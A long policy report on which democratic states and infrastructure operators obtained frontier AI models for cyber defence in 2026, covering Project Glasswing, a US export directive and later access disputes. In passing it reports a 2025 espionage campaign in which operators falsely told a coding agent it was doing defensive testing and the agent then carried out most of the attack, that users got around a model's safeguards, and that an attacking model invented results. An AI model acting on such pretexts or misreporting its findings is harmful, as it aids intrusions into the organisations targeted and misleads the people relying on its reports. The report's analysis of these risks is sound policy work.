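# Access to frontier AI models for democratic states and the defence of critical infrastructure

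## What access to a frontier AI model means, and why infrastructure defenders want it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 the best of these models became good enough at analysing software to find flaws that nobody had noticed and work out how an intruder could use them. Power grids, hospitals, banks and water utilities all run on software that contains such flaws. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, make the models, and those companies and their governments decide who may use them. Most democratic states therefore need their permission to use a tool that could help defend or attack essential services.

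### Frontier models, closed and open

Lawmakers mostly define a frontier model by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The European Union sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, while California and *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, set it at 10²⁶. California keeps its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Training compute is only a rough guide to how well a model finds software flaws. *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, uses "frontier AI" to mean the most advanced models, a looser definition that is more practical for cyber defence.

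*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) counts Grok, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini among frontier AI models. It calls the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". Between them, the two producer states hold roughly nine-tenths of the computing power for frontier AI.

How a company releases a model partly determines how much a state that uses it depends on that company. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or a cloud partner's. Customers send requests and receive answers, and the company can refuse a request, record it, or end the service. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models for all customers worldwide after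 a US Commerce Department directive barred foreign nationals from them. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Several Chinese companies release their best models this way, including Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, so running the model requires a lot of expensive hardware even though the download is free. Closed models have so far performed better on the hardest cyber tasks.

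### The life of a software flaw

Claude Mythos Preview is good at finding security flaws, though Anthropic did not train it specifically for that. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page attributes this strength to the model's general skill with code, because a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find and fix its flaws. How much that skill helps a water utility depends on the stage a flaw has reached. In *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, CERT/CC, a long-standing American centre that coordinates the handling of flaws, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment.

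Suppose there is a flaw in the software of a programmable logic controller, the small industrial computer that opens valves and starts pumps. The first person to find it could be an engineer at the manufacturer, an outside researcher, or an attacker. Until the people who could fix the flaw know about it, it is a zero-day vulnerability and has no patch. A frontier AI model helps anyone looking for the flaw, whether they want to fix it or exploit it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how one such model, Mythos Preview, works. Given a program and a short instruction, it goes through the code, guesses where the program might fail, tests those guesses, and returns a report. This used to take skilled researchers weeks.

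The report can include an exploit, meaning code or a method that uses the flaw to take control of the system. Many flaws never give anyone that control, because they are harmless in practice or work only under rare conditions. A defender wants the exploit as proof that the flaw needs urgent attention, but an attacker can use the same exploit to break in, so a developer has trouble helping defenders without also helping attackers.

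An attacker who finds a flaw keeps it secret and uses it, while an honest finder reports it to the manufacturer or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The manufacturer's analysts then check whether the report is correct and rank it against the others. Models can help check reports, but they also generate more of them, some of which are wrong. Woodward and Rogoyski note that in a 2025 espionage campaign the attackers' model overstated its findings and invented results, so people had to verify them by hand. Defenders have to check their models' findings the same way. Once a report is confirmed, the manufacturer writes and tests a patch, and models can help with this too. In a two-year competition that the American defence research agency DARPA finished in August 2025, automated systems found and patched flaws in real open-source projects.

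Publishing the patch alerts both customers and attackers to the flaw, so customers need to update before attackers exploit it. Mosk cites earlier research in which attacks on a flaw rose by several orders of magnitude after its disclosure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency therefore considers how long customers will need to obtain, test and apply a patch when it sets a disclosure date, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. A model that helps attackers write exploits faster leaves customers less time to update.

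Only the utility can carry out the last step, which is to establish that it owns the affected controller, then get the patch, test it and install it. Until it does, the pumps are as exposed as they were before anyone found the flaw. Figures on discovery and patching do not cover this step. Mosk, who measured how many flaws software makers disclosed and fixed, points out that a vendor's fix does not show whether or when users installed it.

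Faster discovery of flaws can therefore outpace repair. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models an organisation as a network of connected systems in which new flaws keep appearing and repairs wait in a queue of limited capacity. In this model, faster discovery is not enough by itself, because resilience depends on how many repairs the organisation can complete, how well it picks the urgent ones, and how tightly its systems are connected. The result is theoretical, but the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects something similar. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*, he told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates as AI speeds up the finding of flaws.

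A utility can also benefit from a frontier model that it does not use itself. It did not write the software in its controllers and usually cannot repair it, so the manufacturer is the one that needs access to find and patch vulnerabilities. The utility itself can use a model to check how its systems are set up, decide which patches matter most, and spot intruders. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists hardening systems and improving threat detection among the defensive uses. Companies that monitor networks for clients report that AI has cut the time needed to investigate an incident from hours to minutes.

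### Infrastructure, its owners and its old machines

American law has defined critical infrastructure since 2001 as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government sorts them into 16 sectors but has found it harder to list them individually. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a federal database grew from 160 key assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. A later, stricter list had 1,404 entries in May 2021. Whoever gives critical infrastructure priority access to a model will have to decide who belongs on such a list.

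A government's access to a frontier AI model does not automatically give access to the operators of critical infrastructure, much of which is privately owned. Private firms own more than 80 percent of American energy infrastructure, according to a CISA figure in the National Security Archive's *Critical Infrastructure* collection. Water systems have both public and private operators, and most are small. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) counts nearly 49,500 community water systems in the United States, of which 81 percent serve 3,300 people or fewer.

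Many infrastructure operators would struggle to use a frontier AI model. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), testimony to Congress from the US Government Accountability Office, describes water systems that are short of staff and money, with old equipment that is often incompatible with modern security tools. The cost of meeting clean water rules competes with cybersecurity for the same budget. An attack on a water system can also disrupt hospitals, which need water to care for patients, and power stations, which need it for steam and cooling.

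Security flaws in operational technology, the computers that control physical processes, are hard to fix quickly. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the US standards institute NIST, compares these systems with office IT. An office can often install updates automatically and restart its machines, but a treatment plant runs continuously, so its owner must plan an outage days or weeks ahead, and both the vendor and the plant need to test the update first. Office hardware lasts three to five years, while control equipment often lasts 10 to 15 and sometimes longer, so the vendor may have stopped issuing patches for it. Some controllers lack the computing power for modern protections. In some cases, a plant that installs another company's security product without its vendor's approval loses that vendor's support.

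Attacks on American water utilities in the summer of 2026 showed how little skill some break-ins take. CISA (2026) reported on 30 July that attackers were reaching controllers left open to the internet, changing the passwords to lock out the operators, and disconnecting the devices. Residents of some towns had to boil their water, and some utilities ran their plants by hand. The agency advised utilities to take the controllers off the internet, set proper passwords and restrict remote connections to known machines.

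The security company Forescout found no confirmation that the attackers had used any catalogued software flaw. It did find 22 exposed controllers in the affected cities, and 19 of them appeared to run software with a flaw made public in 2017, about nine years earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Despite federal warnings, thousands of U.S. industrial controllers used in water systems*. Forescout could not tell whether those devices belonged to the utilities under attack or had the setting that makes the flaw usable.

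Woodward and Rogoyski accept that basic failings of this kind still account for most successful intrusions, and they describe the danger of being cut off from frontier models as a future one. Defenders want the models now because they expect attackers to have them and because repairs take a long time. An operator that needs months to install a patch gains a great deal if its supplier finds the flaw before an attacker does. In *Frontier AI cyber resilience*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority tells the firms it supervises that the models can help them find and analyse their weaknesses more quickly, but can also amplify the threats against them.

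### Kinds of access

"Access" covers several different permissions, and a country can have one while lacking another.

Evaluation access is permission to test what a model can do. Public institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation seek it, as do regulators and independent testing organisations. They may need to test a model without its usual safeguards. When the two institutes compared Kimi K3 with closed American models in July 2026, they ran the closed models with system-level safeguards off to measure their full capabilities. The EU's AI Office has a legal power to request access for evaluation, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that developers are reluctant to give it because the office is also their regulator. The EU's code of practice for AI developers asks them to give outside evaluators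 "appropriate access" but does not define the phrase.

Defensive access is permission to use a model to find and fix flaws in one's own systems. Software makers, banks, security companies, infrastructure operators and national cyber agencies want it. The best-known case is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early use of Mythos Preview. The wider policy of giving vetted defenders stronger cyber capabilities than everyone else, or earlier access to them, is called differential access.

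Ordinary commercial use, available to any paying customer, includes help with programming, fraud detection and office work. It may be of limited value to a security team because the public versions of the leading American models restrict high-risk cyber tasks. Losing it still disrupts work, as it did in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its models and businesses that had built them into their operations stopped mid-task.

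When a government announces that it "has access" to a model, it may mean only that a testing institute has spent weeks with it, while no hospital or grid operator in the country is allowed to use it. The institute can warn operators about coming threats, but it cannot search their systems on their behalf.

### What "equitable" can mean

Complaints about unfair access rest on at least three ideas of fairness, and they pull apart in practice.

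Equal access means everyone gets the same model at the same time and on the same terms. This is easy to check, but by this definition a global bank and a village waterworks have equal access once each has an account, even though only the bank has staff who can act on the results.

Allocating access by need or exposure would favour whoever stands to lose most. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on research about "trailing-edge organisations", under-resourced bodies with old systems that face AI-assisted attackers and cannot absorb AI defences. They argue that a whole state can end up in that position if price, poor infrastructure or another country's export decision keeps its defenders from using the best models. But need is hard to rank. Small systems make up 81 percent of American community waterworks but serve only 7 percent of customers. Fewer than 10 percent of the waterworks serve 10,000 people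 or more, and these reach 84 percent of customers. The large utilities would therefore come first if need meant the number of people at risk, and the small ones if it meant weak defences. A third option is to give the model to companies whose software is widely used, because one repair protects every customer who installs it.

Procedural fairness concerns how decisions about access are made. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and with what recourse for those who lose out. It contrasts the AI Office, whose powers rest on a published statute, with an American executive order of June 2026 that offers the US government a first look at models above a classified threshold. A fair procedure can still produce very unequal access, and a company that allocates a model sensibly by need, but in private, can leave the organisations it turned down with no way to appeal.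 Critics who call the same arrangement inequitable may therefore want opposite changes to it.

Frontier models help attackers as well as defenders, so access is not only a question of how to share a scarce good. In a 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, the operators told the company's coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing. The agent then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. Each organisation that gains access may repair systems on which others depend, but it is also one more place from which the capability could leak or be misused. Tight limits reduce that risk, but defenders without access must then wait for other people's patches while attackers look for another way to get the same capability. A handful of companies and two governments decide where to draw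 the line, and most of the states affected have no say in the decision.

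## Who got access in 2026, who waited and who was cut off

### Project Glasswing's first members

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale, warning that its skill at finding security flaws made that too risky. Instead, the company gave the model to the members of Project Glasswing, for which it listed eleven launch partners besides itself. Seven were large technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom. The others were the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. All eleven are based in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software joined them, bringing the total to roughly 50. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover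 their use of the model.

Governments mostly got access to test the model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that American agencies, including CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, tried it for cyber defence and espionage. A US official said the NSA got access through Project Glasswing, according to the trade news site GovConWire. At first, only a few other countries could run evaluations, including Britain through its AI Security Institute.

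No EU body had access in April, although EU institutions openly asked for it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, obtained a Mythos model in September after five months of negotiations, according to the French trade site BDM (*Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). That puts the start of the talks in April, about when the first members began work.

The US government secured early testing rights with five AI developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that on 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in 2024, which the centre had since renegotiated.

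### 2 June: a wider programme and an executive order

On 2 June Anthropic announced it was extending Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a broader membership than in April, with power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware now better represented. Many of the newcomers were vendors or non-profits whose code governments and other organisations rely on. Anthropic did not name the countries, so the announcement does not show whether Japan, South Korea, India, Canada or Australia had a member.

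The two announcements add up to about 200 organisations, and Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos by early June. That figure is better read as the number Anthropic had accepted, because each of the 150 newcomers had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access, and Anthropic did not publish when they did so.

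The same day, President Trump signed the executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the US government access to models above a classified threshold before their own trusted partners get it. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* puts the proposed review at 30 days. The order also set up a clearinghouse for federal agencies to handle reports of software flaws, and gave agencies until August to create a formal process for assessing what models could do in cyber operations.

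The White House later presented the resulting review framework to the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. It did not publish the framework, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Allied governments therefore had no public text to help them work out when they might get access to a new model.

The EU seemed close to getting access. In early June it agreed with Anthropic that ENISA would receive Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

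### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards that block many security-related requests, and Anthropic sold it to the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted Glasswing members received it at first.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who was acting on a report that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. It was an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. This one required a licence for any export or re-export of the Mythos and Fable models, and for any transfer of them within a country, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export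 Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The requirement covered every foreign person in the world, whether a customer in Paris, a Canadian working in Texas or one of Anthropic's own foreign employees in California. The letter applied to foreigners inside the United States because American export law treats releasing controlled technology to them as an export. Anthropic described the letter as an order to suspend foreigners' access, while Mayer Brown describes it as a licence requirement. Anthropic had no licence, so it had to suspend access under either description.

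Lutnick cited two legal powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

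Mayer Brown found the use of these powers new in several respects. The June letter covered the model itself, whereas a January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce, covered a model's weights. The letter also treated remote use of the model as an export, even though Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. In three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it did not yet have any. The military intelligence rule is tied to specific countries, and the department had never before used it to require licences for every foreigner regardless of country or purpose.

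Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside. It argued, among other things, that the directive went beyond the government's powers under the statute.

The directive did not bar American citizens, but they lost the models as well. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Even parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5, according to GovConWire. Businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no remedy under their contracts, as Woodward and Rogoyski note.

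Anthropic's other models remained available, including the April model, Mythos Preview. Some Glasswing members could still use it, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*, so the directive put them back on a model two months older. Organisations that had been waiting for Mythos 5, including ENISA, had no such fallback.

G7 leaders met at Évian in France at about this time, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined them for a working lunch. Europeans had hoped to raise the directive there, but according to RUSI they did not discuss it, and the meeting settled nothing about allied access. The main news from the meeting was that the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to grade the severity of flaws in AI models. Within a week of the directive, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had signed an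 open letter asking the US government to lift it.

### How the restrictions came off

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two steps, four days apart, and published accounts sometimes run them together.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. Axios saw the letter and quotes it in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions stayed in place on Fable 5, and on Mythos 5 for organisations not on the list.

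Anthropic described the list as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, while Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) refers to "trusted" big companies and agencies. By both accounts, every organisation on it was American. The exemption for foreign employees therefore covered a French engineer at a listed American company, but not one at a French grid operator.

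On 30 June Lutnick sent a third letter, withdrawing the licence requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which it says came 18 days after the original order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the reported technique. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July.

The German Marshall Fund dates the partial return of Mythos 5 to 30 June, but most accounts give 26 June. The dates are compatible because approval came before access. The government approved the listed organisations on 26 June, and Anthropic said that day that it was still setting up their access. By 30 June, Anthropic had reported restoring access for "a set of US organizations".

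On 1 July, Anthropic announced in a note added to a post that access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was restored, but not all the earlier users of Mythos 5 had it back. According to the post, only the American organisations had the model, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to extend it to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. The licence requirement had gone, but the company continued to clear recipients with Washington.

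In the same post, Anthropic also offered designated US government agencies something in return: expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It said it would assign technical staff to work alongside the government's evaluators and provide computing power for their tests.

### Government approval without an order

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners approved by the government. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. By 25 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had shared plans for a limited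 rollout in a memo. The company announced it publicly on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter.

OpenAI described the partners as a group "whose participation has been shared with the government", which might mean only that it had sent the government a list of their names. Wingrove and Metz reported that the government had approved the partners. OpenAI presented the limit as a short-term step and expected to release the model more widely within weeks.

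Access was still a source of tension as NATO leaders prepared to meet in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. European allies wanted the models, and Washington had moved within a month from a worldwide ban to talk of including international partners. Two days before the summit, Stanciuc expected the subject to be debated informally but barely mentioned in the official proceedings. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, told Politico that NATO had to adapt as AI changed the threats it faced.

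Reports later in July described a broader approval system. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies and other bodies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relays that report and identifies the mechanism as a programme called Gold Eagle. The programme covered the membership lists of both Project Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar scheme. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

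Both accounts could be accurate. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, so a company that ignored the White House's wishes in July would not have broken the June directive. But it would have been defying a government that had shown a few weeks earlier that it could shut a model down in an afternoon.

### ENISA's wait

On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5. News reports put ENISA's wait at three or five months because they count from different events. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts three months from the model's release to selected partners in June, while Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) counts three months from when Anthropic promised access. The five-month figure counts from the start of negotiations in April.

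The directive was in force for only 18 days of that time. ENISA still lacked the model for more than two months after Lutnick withdrew the directive, while Anthropic cleared foreign recipients with the US government. None of these reports shows how much of the delay was due to the company, Washington or the negotiations in Brussels.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Anthropic's Mythos 5 to evaluate the model's cyber capabilities and security defences, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). BDM reported that the agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission's announcement covered only ENISA, not European power companies or hospitals.

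Anthropic had also released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, nine days before the Commission's announcement. Nieuws.nl reported that the EU agency still had no access to it.

### The dispute over British testing

Britain had enjoyed better access than the EU until then. Its AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's models before release, including Mythos Preview in April. In the weeks before Fable 5's release, it also helped test the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This access depended on the companies' goodwill, because the institute had no legal right to see unreleased models.

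Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, the first time the company had left it out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried that the decision was part of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. The government's spokesperson pointed out that the institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so British testers had not lost access to every American developer's models.

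Like the institute, other foreign bodies went without access. Anthropic said in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. It had described the partial return of Mythos 5 in almost the same terms at the end of June.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received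 the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

It is unclear when the White House first made the request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that an order in September prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released that model only to American organisations on 1 September, so either it had received the request by then or it restricted the model before being asked. Butcher calls it an order, while Politico describes it as a request. No account mentions a legal instrument like the one used in June.

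The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give the institute early access to their models without White House opposition. Butcher credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the companies affected. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

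The reported reversal allowed the companies to share their models but did not require them to. Neither Butcher nor the Reuters account gives a date on which the institute received Mythos 5.1. The British government was also planning to use frontier AI to protect its departments from cyberattacks, which would require defensive access.

### Dates of access compared

The table covers April to October 2026. "Promised" means the date on which a company or government announced or agreed to the access.

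| Recipient | Promised | Received | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing members (about 50) | 7 April | April | Defensive: Mythos Preview |
| UK AI Security Institute | No public date | April | Evaluation: Mythos Preview |
| Further Glasswing members (about 150, in over 15 countries) | 2 June | After each met the security requirements | Defensive: Mythos Preview |
| Paying customers worldwide | 9 June | 9 June; cut off 12 June; restored 1 July | Commercial: Fable 5 |
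| US organisations on the Commerce Department's list | 26 June | By 30 June | Defensive: Mythos 5 |
| Glasswing members outside the US | 30 June, with no date set | Still waiting on 1 July | Defensive: Mythos 5 |
| OpenAI's selected partners | 26 June | From late June | Limited preview: GPT-5.6 |
| ENISA | Early June | Confirmed 10 September | Evaluation: Mythos 5 |
| Selected US organisations | 1 September | From 1 September | Restricted release: Mythos 5.1 |
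| UK AI Security Institute | None at launch | Withheld in September; US objection reportedly dropped by 11 October | Evaluation: Mythos 5.1 |

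## The case for giving democratic states the most capable models

The argument for giving democratic states the most capable models has five premises:

1. Frontier models make cyberattacks cheaper.
2. Hostile states and criminals will have such models.
3. Defenders who lack comparable tools will fall behind.
4. Countries share infrastructure, so one ally's weak defences endanger the others.
5. Democratic governments answer for their citizens' safety.

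Supporters conclude that democratic states should have the best models to defend their infrastructure. The first four premises are empirical, so evidence can count against them. The fifth is mostly moral, because although voters can punish a government that fails to protect them, the argument also assumes that the government has a duty to protect them. A government witness described such a failure to a UK Parliament committee, saying that ransomware attacks on local councils had cut front-line workers off from information they needed to protect vulnerable people. The witness added that such failures erode public trust in the institutions that run the country.

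A government's duty to its own citizens does not oblige a foreign company to supply it with anything. Proponents must therefore also argue either that whoever controls the models has a moral obligation to people abroad, or that sharing the models serves American interests. The premise about shared infrastructure is meant to support the second claim.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known evidence that models reduce the human work needed for attacks is the 2025 espionage campaign in which Anthropic's coding agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic detected the campaign in September, disclosed it in November, and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had built a framework around the agent, and people stepped in at only a few decision points. Woodward and Rogoyski note that only a small number of the intrusions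 succeeded, out of roughly thirty targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government.

The group's tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source. Independent analysts thought the coordination and the number of targets were new. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a shortage of skilled people has been the main limit on how many attacks anyone can carry out, and in this case a model did much of the work such people would have done.

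All the figures come from Anthropic, which makes the agent. They describe how the group divided the work between people and the model, so they do not show how much money the model saved or how many break-ins the same people would have managed without it. The campaign is also evidence that hostile states can get good models, since this group used an American company's commercial product.

### Tests of what models can attack

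In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on eighteen months of progress by publicly available models in a realistic simulated attack on a company. At the start, the best model made almost no progress. By early 2026 the best model completed more than half of the attack, nearly six times as many steps as the best model had at the start, and a full attempt cost about £65. No model completed the whole attack. The models did much worse when they had to work out how a finished program functioned (reverse engineering) or keep track of several processes at the same time. Their attacks also tended to be fairly easy to detect, according to the NCSC.

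In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in an AI Security Institute (AISI) test called The Last Ones. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had also completed the institute's other test, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. That test is the closest of these to an attack on a power station or waterworks.

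On 1 December the institute published results from a much harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a way in. The models were connected to the network without login details and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

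*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the institute's caveats to the result. Several made the task easier than a real attack. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections, and the systems lacked the most recent patches. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Automated protection was running, but there was no security team to respond to an intrusion. In other ways a real network might be easier to attack, because this one had no legacy systems and no users to make mistakes. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

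The absence of a security team may matter less than it seems, because a real operator can miss an intruder completely. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that CISA's testers broke into two American critical infrastructure organisations and got deep into both networks, but only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are too few to generalise from.

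In August, Woodward and Rogoyski wrote that AI exploits existing gaps and does not yet create access where basic security is sound. Zero Energy is evidence against that, because the network's designers had tried to make it secure and the NCSC had helped to review it. The router mistake weakens this evidence, since it is the kind of gap Woodward and Rogoyski meant.

### What attackers were using by late 2026

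Real attackers seem to have been using weaker tools than the ones in these tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared by 22 September. On 24 November, however, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were combining legitimate security-testing software with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker only capabilities that were already available.

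These reports support the premise that AI makes attacks cheaper, but they give much less support to the idea that ordinary criminals already have the best models. An earlier NCSC assessment, which looked ahead to 2027, had predicted that only highly capable states would have the money, training data and expertise to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, while most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source models.

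China is one of those highly capable states and has its own frontier developers, so the second premise is hard to dispute in its case. For Russia, Iran and North Korea, whether it holds depends on how fast they can build, steal or download comparable models. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports concern that all four may catch up quickly.

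The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, published in November, warns in its headline of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. The agency blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving long-standing weaknesses in place and calls for urgent investment in resilience.

### Who makes the case

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, issued a joint warning. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They said that adversaries were already using AI to move faster and that defenders had to do the same.

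The warning supports the idea that defenders need AI, but it contains no request for access to any particular model. The practical advice in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) is mostly familiar: take systems off the internet where possible, patch faster, deal with unsupported equipment, limit who can log in, and rehearse for incidents. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) called the statement light on details. The agency heads also wrote that "success will not come from having the most tools". They published the statement ten days after the US Commerce Department's directive, while Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were switched off. Two of the six signatories worked for the US government.

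According to Woodward and Rogoyski, France's president argued publicly that European governments cannot rely on a model that someone else can shut down without notice. Estonia's cyber ambassador spoke about the threat to NATO as a whole and wanted the alliance to adapt to AI.

Woodward and Rogoyski make the fullest case. They argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of a country's cyber defence. Without it, they say, a country's defenders lose tools while the threat is rising, and its companies become less productive than competitors abroad. They think the lost productivity may matter as much as the weaker defence for small, open economies that trade in digital services.

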